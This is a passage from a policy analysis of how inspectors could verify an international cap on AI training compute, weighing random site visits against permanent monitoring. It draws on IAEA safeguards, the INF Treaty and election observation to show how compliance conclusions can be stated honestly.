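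Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could define a refusal as a violation in its own right and treat it as a sign of a more serious one. How strong a sign it is depends on how often compliant sites refuse. Suppose ten of the 200 sites are in violation and always refuse inspectors, while compliant sites refuse one visit in 50. A randomly drawn site that refuses then has a 72% chance of being in violation:

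0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.72

If compliant operators refused one visit in five to protect trade secrets, the probability that an operator who refused was violating the agreement would be only 21%. Less intrusive inspections would therefore make a refusal stronger evidence of a violation, because compliant operators would have fewer reasons to refuse.

Partial access can be just as misleading. If the host closes a fifth of the building to inspectors and the violation is there, q is zero for that visit. Inspectors should treat the closed rooms as uninspected, and the agreement could let them demand other evidence, such as the network traffic in and out of those rooms.

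### When less computing power is enough

A sample can also give a correct answer to a question that no longer matters. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose the computing needed for a given capability halved every year. This rate is invented, but it shows what would happen to a fixed rule:

| Years after the agreement | Computing needed | H100s needed for 30 days | Power |
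|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 10 MW |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,250 | 1.25 MW |
| 7 | 7.8 × 10²² FLOP | About 80 | 0.08 MW |

If the agreement forbade only runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could, after one year, legally train a model as capable as one just over the limit, using half as much computing. Inspectors could then visit every site, find no violation and correctly report that the state was complying, although the agreement no longer prevented the danger it was written to address.

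Negotiators could lower the cap each year, but inspectors would then have to find smaller runs. In Shavit's scheme, halving the run size doubles the number of chips to inspect. Hidden sites would be a bigger problem. After three years in this example, a forbidden run would fit in a data centre too small for satellites to find reliably. After seven, it would fit in one whose air conditioning looked like that of an ordinary office.

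Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect searches for hidden sites to fail before monitoring of known chips does. A verifier that already tracks a chip can keep tracking it when the cap falls, although it will have more small groups of chips to watch. Faster chips also make the search harder, because the same computing power fits in a smaller building.

Current proposals differ widely on where a cap should start. Koopmanschap and Barten found four with specific figures, which would forbid training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At the speed of the illustrative run, a developer could reach the lowest limit in about 30 days with 1,000 H100s. Reaching the highest in the same time would take about a million H100s and roughly 1,000 MW of power, which would be very hard to hide. A higher starting limit would give inspectors more time before training requirements fell so far that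 violations became undetectable, but it would permit more powerful models in the meantime.

Governments could try to slow the fall in the hardware needed to train a dangerous model by restricting research on training methods, though inspectors would find those restrictions hard to check. The AI Futures Project wants both countries to advance by using more chips rather than better methods, since ideas can leak to a secret project more easily than chips can. It also treats the agreement as temporary. Astral Codex Ten argues that once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, countries that distrust each other will no longer be able to verify such a deal, so they should achieve their goals for it within a decade or two.

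A state can also change its behaviour faster than inspectors can return. A state with a million legally owned H100s could, in principle, complete the illustrative run within about seven hours of leaving the agreement. Inspectors who found no violations the previous month would have had no warning. *Additional research for Plan A* includes an objection to *Plan A* from Tom Davidson, who compares such a stock of chips to dry tinder. The post suggests a version of the plan that mainly limits computing power instead of training methods. This would be easier to enforce, and a state that left the agreement would have fewer chips to redirect.

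## Should inspectors sample large sites or watch all of them?

Inspectors who visit a data centre occasionally can miss work that has finished, moved or not yet begun. They would miss much less if they watched the site all year. This might be practical if there are few enough large sites. Epoch AI lists 99 AI data centres and has a separate database of more than 500 chip clusters and supercomputers, last updated in March 2026. Very few sites are at the top of the size range. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Epoch AI expected five data centres of a gigawatt (1,000 MW) or more to come online during the year.

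The total depends on the size at which a site counts as large. Epoch AI's list covers about 46% of the world's AI computing power, so on the earlier rough estimate of 58 million H100s, about 31 million are elsewhere. Watching those would add about 310 sites if each held 100,000, or about 3,100 if each held 10,000. But the biggest sites are growing fast, so a team at one gate could soon watch over far more chips. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion will have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice as many as Colossus 2 has now.

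### Four proposals

Wasil and colleagues start from periodic visits, in which inspectors would compare chip identifiers with the declared inventory, check that the site's total computing power is under the limit, and look for signs of tampering. Because an operator could hide hardware or doctor the logs, Wasil and colleagues want to combine visits with satellite images, energy data, informants and other methods that cover each other's gaps. They mention keeping inspectors at some sites permanently only as an option. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar mix of automatic reports from chips, audits of major data centres and challenge inspections.

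Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would send inspectors only to the largest clusters. Chips would report on their own use remotely, and inspectors would check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the reporting. Belfield wants visits to be this narrow to protect companies' trade secrets. In the 1990s, fear of losing such secrets led the American pharmaceutical industry to lobby against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Belfield treats inspections as a distant goal, since the IAEA didn't agree on a model inspection agreement until 13 years after its founding. Belfield also expects an AI agency to consist of American allies, without China, so inspections would be easier than under an agreement between rivals.

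The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is designed for rival states and calls for the most extensive inspection. It would require continuous on-site verification at every group of chips above the equivalent of 16 H100s. The methods could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network sensors, and reruns of declared jobs. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval before any training run above 10²² FLOP started. The drafters want people on site because they think chip owners could get around remote monitoring of today's chips.

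*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) proposes relying first on monitoring and using inspections as a backup. A global network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, as well as voluntary reports from companies. Inspectors would visit a site when something looked wrong or a state asked them to, and would routinely visit the most important facilities.

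Andersson Sundén and colleagues draw on a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties among many states, an international institution supplied the inspectors 47% of the time. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did.

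These figures describe how governments designed past treaties, not how many violations each design caught. Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not give the counts behind the eightfold to ninefold difference, and institutions may use more cameras because they have more sites to cover. The figures are therefore good evidence that an international body can run a large monitoring system, but weak evidence that monitoring works better than visits. States can also monitor each other permanently without an institution, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

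### Thirteen years at a factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of medium range, including the Soviet SS-20. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years and watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried an SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah.

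According to the commentary on the draft treaty, the inspectors could weigh any vehicle leaving the factory that was large enough to hold a relevant missile, and in some cases X-ray it, but they could not go inside the trucks or the factory. This worked because a missile is large and has to leave by a gate, so the inspectors did not have to understand everything that happened inside.

AI chips have to enter and leave a building physically. Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring this movement at data centres highly feasible within two years, and think existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. International inspectors would probably install their own cameras inside.

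Inspectors at a gate would not see a forbidden training run, however, because the resulting model can leave over a network cable or be used remotely without leaving the building. The treaty's drafters think that monitoring power, heat and network traffic from outside would give some clues, but that reasonable assurance would probably also require cameras, features in the chips or inspectors inside. Votkinsk is therefore a good precedent for counting chips and for hosting foreign inspectors next to a site, but not for checking a cap on training.

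### Detection and secrecy

An inspectorate as busy as the IAEA could achieve a lot without stationing inspectors permanently at any site. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The same number of visits, spread over the 99 data centres on Epoch AI's list, would give each about 30 a year. At 27 random visits a year, inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching the illustrative 30-day training run, provided they could recognise it whenever they visited during it.

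Permanent monitoring has a much bigger advantage when the run is hard to recognise. Suppose that a day of observation has only a 5% chance of exposing a run in progress. Twenty-seven one-day visits, spread randomly over the year, would then have about an 11% chance of catching it. A team or a set of sensors that was there for all 30 days would have a 79% chance:

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

As with repeated visits, this assumes that the chance of detection on each day is independent of the others. If a disguise that works on the first day works on all 30, a permanent team would do no better than visiting inspectors. Constant presence removes the gaps between visits and the warning before each one, but it does not by itself make the evidence easier to interpret.

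The equipment that could interpret it is not ready. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their schemes combines special-purpose verification hardware with the kind of mutually trusted data centre described earlier. A verifier that started before this equipment was ready would have to rely more on people, cameras and power meters.

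Operators may find either approach intrusive. A visiting inspector sees a site briefly but may need to open racks and examine records. A resident inspector has months to learn the staff's routines and the building's weak points, which would be useful to a spy or saboteur. Cameras and sensors can be less revealing if they record only what the agreement requires, but the operator must trust that they do nothing else.

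The draft treaty gives inspectors less physical access to sites that matter to national security and relies more on automated checks there. Its drafters admit that intelligence agencies and armed forces may want no monitoring at all, and that owners of other sites may consider this special treatment unfair. A government planning a secret training run would probably choose one of these sensitive sites, so the automated checks there would need to be as likely to expose the run as resident inspectors are elsewhere.

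### Staff and cost

Stationing 30 inspectors at each of the 99 listed sites would require 2,970 inspectors, more than ten times the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. According to the draft treaty's commentary, the American nuclear safety regulator keeps only two resident inspectors at each power plant. Following that model at the 99 data centres would require 198. But covering one post around the clock takes about five people, so two inspectors would have to rely on cameras and sensors for most of the week.

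Periodic visits take fewer people. Baker cites an IAEA account in which stocktaking at a large nuclear facility takes up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days. If a data centre needed the same effort, checking all 99 once a year would take at most 13,860 inspector-days, or about 70 inspectors working 200 days each. A site with a million chips might take longer, even if inspectors checked only a sample. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use now, but calls it labour-intensive and no substitute for continuous monitoring.

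Finding qualified inspectors could be harder than paying them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced staff because it limits their service to seven years. A monitoring system could partly avoid this problem by having people with ordinary technical training watch gates and cameras and keeping a small group of AI experts for suspicious cases.

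Even highly paid inspectors would cost little compared with the largest data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical capital cost at about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. Thirty inspectors earning $500,000 each would cost $15 million a year, or 0.05% of the capital cost of a one-gigawatt site. If the owner spread that capital cost over five years, it would come to about $16 million a day. A one-day shutdown would therefore cost about as much as a year of the inspectors' pay, so negotiators should worry more about inspections interrupting the site's work than about what inspectors earn.

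Baker tried to estimate the cost of such interruptions. Nuclear energy sales make up about 0.4% of world economic output, so if each facility loses two days of production a year to inspections, the loss is about 0.002% of world output. The 0.006% loss from chip inspections mentioned earlier would be three times as large, but that figure deliberately exaggerates by assuming that AI chips produce everything in the world economy. It covers visits to a sample of chips, not permanent monitoring. Cameras need not interrupt work, but requiring slow cables between chips, or requiring sites to switch off hardware that nobody can verify, could cost far more than sample visits or cameras.

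### The smallest site to watch

Permanent monitoring looks affordable for 99 sites, but that depends on where negotiators set the size threshold. The table starts from the draft treaty's calculations of how long a site would need to reach the proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The third column divides the world's roughly 58 million H100s by the threshold, which gives an upper limit on the number of sites because many are far larger than the minimum. The last column assumes a team of 30 paid $130,000 each, one kilowatt per H100 and Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, which may not hold for small sites.

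| Smallest site covered | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Most sites there could be | Team's yearly pay as a share of the site's capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 580 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 5,800 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 58,000 | 13% |
| 16 H100s | 2 years | 3.6 million | About 800% |

A verifier could station inspectors permanently at every site above a threshold of 100,000 H100s, but an unmonitored data centre just below that size could break the cap within hours. Lowering the threshold to 16 H100s would mean that an unmonitored group of chips needed two years to break the cap, but no verifier could station a team at every group above that size.

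If the cap were 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest among current proposals, a verifier could concentrate on a few hundred large sites, provided it could also tell whether smaller ones were being used together. At the same speed, a site with 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach that cap, and one with 100,000 would need about four months.

Negotiators can also reduce the number of sites. The draft treaty would make owners of clusters below 1,000 H100s move their chips into larger monitored buildings and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would have to be able to reach every remaining cluster from an international airport within, for example, 12 hours. If a state still had too many sites to monitor, it would have to merge more of them. Inspectors could therefore permanently monitor all but the smallest groups of chips only if governments first reorganised much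 of the industry.

The drafters expect to register clusters of 10,000 H100s or more on day 1, clusters of 1,000 by day 10, clusters of 100 by day 100, and clusters of 16 only in the second year. Until then, the verifier would have to sample smaller sites or leave them unchecked.

### What inspectors would still sample

Permanent monitoring of large sites would save inspectors time, which would be most useful for checking small sites. In the earlier stratified sample, visiting all ten large sites left only ten visits for small ones, so inspectors had a 43% chance of finding at least one of ten violating small sites. If permanent monitoring covered the large sites, inspectors could make all 20 visits to randomly chosen small sites, and the chance would rise to 68%. If only one small site were in violation, they would still miss it nearly nine times in ten.

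Sampling would also be useful inside the monitored buildings. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals in place, according to figures quoted in the draft treaty's commentary, and all of them need to be checked to make sure they still work. Suppose a data centre has 2,000 seals on its network cables, and a violator would have to break 40 to connect enough chips for a forbidden run. Inspectors who examined about 112 seals at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one broken seal.

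Random checks would not be enough for a camera over the only loading door, because a violator might need to disable only that camera. Permanent monitoring can therefore shift the problem of detecting a single violation from the site to the instrument. Inspectors would have to test every such camera or cover the door with a second device that doesn't have the same weaknesses.

Baker suggests sampling chips in two directions. Inspectors would pick chips from the inventory and ask to see them. They would also pick chips from the racks and look them up in the inventory, which can reveal chips the operator never declared. Meanwhile, colleagues would watch the exits so that nobody can carry chips from an unchecked room to one already checked.

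None of these sampling methods would reveal chips in a room that inspectors do not know about. Baker, writing alone and with colleagues, therefore suggests borrowing a practice from the IAEA, whose inspectors compare nuclear buildings with their declared plans. The check is easiest during construction, before walls and equipment cover the places where a hidden room could be.

Cameras also record far more video than people can watch. A site with 100 cameras would produce 876,000 hours of it a year. Software could pick out unusual events, but reviewers would also need to watch a random sample of the remaining footage to check for events the software had missed.

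Inspections triggered by alarms cannot replace random ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically, because states have been reluctant to demand challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. If each of 99 sites raised a false alarm on 1% of days, inspectors would make about 360 unnecessary visits a year, which an agency of the IAEA's size could manage. With 3,200 sites, they would make nearly 12,000. And if a state learned to keep its activity below the trigger, inspectors would get no alarm, but they might still visit the right site at random.

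## What may inspectors certify?

Inspectors need more evidence to certify a broader claim, whether they watch a site all year or visit 20 sites drawn by lot. Suppose inspectors found no violation at the 20 sites they visited in the 200-site state. They could report only on those 20 sites, or also make a claim about the other 180, about undeclared sites, or about the state's conduct as a whole.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What 20 clean random visits supply |
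|---|---|---|
| This site or chip showed no violation | A record of what inspectors checked, and when | All of it, for 20 sites |
| Violations among declared sites are probably below a stated number | A random draw from a fixed list, a count of refusals and a tested value of q | An upper limit on the number of violating sites |
| Inspectors found no sign of undeclared activity | A search beyond the list, using satellites, sales records and informants | Almost nothing |
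| The state complies | All of the above, a reading of what the agreement forbids, and a judgement about the remaining doubt | A small part |

Certifying that a site complies claims more than reporting that an inspector found no violation there, because a visit can miss a violation. If q is 0.7, visits to violating sites miss the violation three times in ten. Missed violations also weaken the claim about all declared sites. With perfect inspections, 20 clean visits rule out 27 or more violating sites at 95% confidence, but with a q of 0.7 they rule out only 39 or more.

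Finding no sign of undeclared activity is stronger evidence of compliance when the search was more likely to detect it. Suppose governments think there is a 20% chance that a state has a hidden data centre. If the search had a 50% chance of revealing one, finding nothing lowers the probability to 11%. If the search had only a 10% chance, the probability falls to 18%. Inspectors could truthfully report in both cases that they found nothing, so they should also estimate how likely the search was to detect undeclared activity.

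Better evidence would not settle every dispute about compliance. Two governments could agree on which computations a data centre had performed but disagree on whether further training of an old model counted as a new training run. They would have to resolve that by interpreting the agreement.

### Declared material and all material

The IAEA publishes a conclusion each year for the states it inspects. Before 1991, it generally reported that states had diverted none of the nuclear material under safeguards (its inspection system), or that inspectors had accounted for all of it. Such a statement could be true of Iraq's declared fuel while Iraq was building an enrichment plant elsewhere. Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues trace in *IAEA Safeguards* how the wording changed after inspectors discovered the Iraqi programme. In its statement for 1991, the agency still reported only on material under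 safeguards, but it admitted that violations "could occur without detection", particularly at undeclared facilities.

In February 1992, the agency's 35-country Board of Governors confirmed that inspectors must check whether declarations are complete as well as correct. IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* sets out the rules for the two main conclusions the agency can now draw about countries that have put all their nuclear material under inspection. To conclude that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", the agency must have found no indication that the state diverted declared material or secretly produced or processed more at declared sites. To conclude that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", it must also have finished looking for undeclared material and activities across the whole state and found no indication of any. The agency calls this the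 broader conclusion and can draw it only where the Additional Protocol is in force. It first did so for two states, in its report for 1999.

For 2025, the agency concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 states, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. In another 63 states with the protocol, the agency was still evaluating whether there was undeclared activity, so its conclusion covered only declared material. It drew the same limited conclusion for 32 states without the protocol.

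The IAEA drew no conclusion for 11 states. They still use an old version of an agreement for countries with little or no nuclear material. That version suspends both the state's duty to submit an initial report on its material and the agency's right to verify it, and the IAEA considers this an insufficient basis for a credible conclusion. A verifier of AI agreements would also need to be free to withhold a conclusion, for example if a state admitted inspectors only to sites it had chosen.

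The agency needs much more than a sample of declared material to reach the broader conclusion. Hibbs and colleagues describe how its analysts work out the routes by which each state could obtain material for a bomb, then look for signs of every step. A state with a uranium plant and a research reactor might divert some uranium, secretly shape it into targets, irradiate them in the reactor and extract plutonium at a hidden site. Inspectors can check the declared plant and reactor by established methods, but they need other evidence of the hidden steps, such as environmental samples or published research. In 2025, the agency acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

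The published wording nevertheless goes beyond the findings. When analysts find no indication of undeclared activity, the agency makes a positive statement about all nuclear material in the country, without giving a probability. In a 2002 document, it acknowledged that all its conclusions are uncertain, and Hibbs and colleagues suggest repeating this in the annual reports. They also point out that the agency measures its performance at declared sites by the probability of detection, and they ask what measure it uses for undeclared activity.

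The agency has to draw its conclusions again each year. IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) records that the agency could not repeat the broader conclusion for one state. The agency also could not draw that conclusion for Ukraine for 2025, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some previously declared material. The European Union noted that the agency had found no indications that would raise a proliferation concern. A state can therefore lose the broader conclusion without being suspected of cheating. If a war or flood cut inspectors off from some of a state's data centres, they should be able to lower their conclusion without accusing anyone.

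### How the United States reports on treaties

The American government also makes its own findings on whether states keep their arms control agreements, and by law the president must report on this every year. The State Department prepares the report with the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence, after consulting the defence and energy secretaries and the country's top military officer. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) explains that officials reach a finding by interpreting the exact wording of the obligation, then comparing it with evidence from intelligence, inspections, public sources, diplomacy and the state itself.

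The department calls an act a violation only if the government has determined that the act breaks a binding agreement. If officials have reason to suspect a violation but the facts or the law remain uncertain, they report a "compliance concern". They can also decline to either clear or accuse a state. For 2024, they found that the evidence did not support concluding that Burma had violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they remained concerned about the country's lack of openness about past nuclear work.

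In the same report, the United States finds itself in compliance with all its obligations, without any such reservation. Some findings about other states appear only in secret annexes, so outsiders cannot check the evidence. The Federation of American Scientists argued in *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* that an earlier edition blamed others while offering little evidence. A national report can draw on intelligence that a government would never give to an international inspectorate, but a rival has little reason to accept its findings.

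American officials have also had to decide how good verification must be before the United States joins a treaty. The usual test is whether verification is "effective", which has never meant that it is certain to catch every violation. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Ronald Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that the United States should be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of it.

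Timing makes Nitze's test hard to pass with occasional visits, even if they have a respectable chance of detecting a violation over a year. In the running example, perfect inspections have a 66% chance of finding at least one of ten violating sites over a year, provided the violation or its traces last. If the ten sites instead finished a forbidden training run in 30 days and erased the traces, inspectors would make only one or two of their 20 visits during the run and would have about an 8% chance of catching it.

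### Why election missions avoid a single verdict

Election observers are often asked whether a vote was "free and fair", but many international missions now avoid the phrase because it has no agreed definition and reduces different findings to one verdict. ODIHR instead assesses how far an election met OSCE commitments, other international standards and national law, and recommends improvements. It sums up the OSCE commitments in seven words: universal, equal, fair, secret, free, transparent and accountable. Freedom and fairness are only two of these, and an election can meet some standards while failing others. In Zimbabwe in 2013, for example, confirming the count would not have shown that some voters could not register.

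ODIHR also warns against treating the mere presence of observers as adding legitimacy to an election. Observers cannot draw general conclusions if the government restricts where they go. ACE Project's *Election Observation* explains that such limits prevent a mission from knowing whether its findings are representative and can justify withdrawing.

AI inspectors could likewise report on each rule separately. They might find that the sampled chips matched the inventory and that operators had wired them as declared, but reach no conclusion about the cap on training. This would be more accurate than an overall verdict, because q differs between rules. But governments and journalists would still want a single answer, and might choose whichever finding suited them.

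### Who should judge?

Iran's case in 2025 shows how inspectors and governments can divide the work. The IAEA's Board of Governors had asked the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, for a full assessment of possible undeclared nuclear material, which he delivered on 31 May (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). In June, Grossi warned that until Iran helped resolve the open questions, the agency would "not be in a position to provide assurance" that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful, according to the IAEA. The governments on the Board then adopted a resolution finding Iran in non-compliance (U.S. government, *U.S. Statement*, 2025). The Board can also report non-compliance to the UN Security Council.

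Iran drew the opposite conclusion from Grossi's assessment. Its atomic energy organisation claimed that the lack of credible evidence of military work reaffirmed the programme's peaceful nature, according to Press TV's *Iran says latest IAEA report attests to peaceful nature* (2025). Careful wording can't prevent such claims, but a detailed public record helps others see what a government has left out.

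If inspectors chose the penalties as well as reporting the facts, states would have more reason to put pressure on them and less reason to let them in. That is a good reason to leave the response to governments. Inspectors must still judge which discrepancies matter and which explanations to believe. Around 2012, some IAEA member states feared that the agency's growing use of information from other governments could bias its conclusions. The IAEA (2013) responded that its conclusions were independent and rested on its own findings. In an agreement between the United States and China, there might be no neutral board with the authority to judge compliance, so each government would decide for itself. A joint technical report would at least give both governments the same facts to start from.

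Inspectors also need a way to report that they could not determine whether a party complied. After the war of June 2025, Iran did not let International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors into the nuclear facilities that had been bombed, and the agency could not verify whether Iran had suspended all enrichment, according to AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The European Union noted that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several of these facilities. This gap in the evidence is serious, but it does not show what Iran did with the material.

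If an agreement makes refusing an inspection a violation in itself, inspectors can report a refusal as one. Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* reports that American officials found Russia in violation of New START for blocking inspections and withholding data, which weakened their ability to check whether it was complying with its warhead limits. Inspectors under an AI agreement could similarly report that a state had broken its duty to admit them, without drawing any conclusion about what its chips were doing.

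False accusations can do great harm. On 7 March 2003, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies disagreed and invaded less than two weeks later. Their own searches later found no such programme.

AI inspectors could also accuse a compliant state because of a faulty check. In the earlier example with a 5% false alarm rate, a verifier who announced a violation after every alarm would be wrong three times out of four. The verifier would do better to report an unresolved discrepancy, hear the operator's explanation and run an independent check. This could prevent a rounding difference in a rerun computation, for example, from causing a diplomatic crisis. But the agreement would need a deadline for answers, or a cheating state could keep the question open until its training run had finished.

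### Reassurance and deterrence

A favourable conclusion can also do harm if governments read too much into it. When the United Arab Emirates received the IAEA's broader conclusion for the fourth year running, its nuclear regulator presented this as proof of the country's commitment to the highest standards, according to Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*. The article did not mention that such conclusions are uncertain.

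The broader conclusion also affects later inspections. As the agency becomes more confident that a state has no undeclared activities, it can reduce its checks on declared material, because the state would need hidden facilities to turn that material into a weapon. This saves effort, but if the conclusion is wrong, the agency has relaxed its checks on a state that is cheating. Suppose an AI verifier cut its visits from 20 to ten after a clean year. With perfect inspections, its chance of finding at least one of ten violating sites would fall from 66% to 41%.

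Supporters of sampling can reply, as Huber and Cankaya do, that inspections can deter cheating even if they aren't certain to detect it. Hibbs and colleagues note that the IAEA's formal objectives include deterring diversion "by the risk of early detection". Baker found no known major failure in the strongest systems for checking missile limits and test bans, although none of them could guarantee detection.

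This reply is stronger when a violation requires more sites. With a q of 0.7, 20 visits have a 52% chance of exposing a state with ten violating sites. By the rule from inspection games, that is enough to deter a state whose penalty would be about as large as its gain. If the state needs only one site, the chance is 7%, and the penalty would have to be more than 13 times the gain. In both cases, deterrence also requires governments to be willing to impose the penalty.

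Deterrence is a reason to carry out inspections, but it does not justify a stronger claim of compliance afterwards. A state that was deterred, one that never wanted to cheat and one that cheated and got lucky can all produce the same clean sample. Baker warns that weak verification can encourage cheating, because each state fears that the others will cheat first. A certificate that overstated the evidence would not remove that fear, since rival governments have experts who can work out how weak the evidence is.

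### A statement for the 200-site state

Suppose that the 20 visits covered only the rules on chip inventories and wiring, and that inspectors had tested themselves beforehand in exercises with staged violations. After a clean year, they could sign this statement:

> During the year, we visited 20 data centres chosen at random from the 200 the state had declared. The state admitted us to all 20 sites and to every room we asked to see. We compared the chips and network cables with the state's declaration and found no violation. In exercises, we recognised about 70% of violations of this kind. On that basis, if 39 or more of the declared sites had been in violation throughout the year, we would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one. We cannot rule out a smaller number. Our chance of detection would have been about 52% with ten violating sites and 7% with one. We did not search for undeclared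 data centres or check compliance with the cap on training. We draw no conclusion on those matters, or on whether the state complies with the agreement as a whole.
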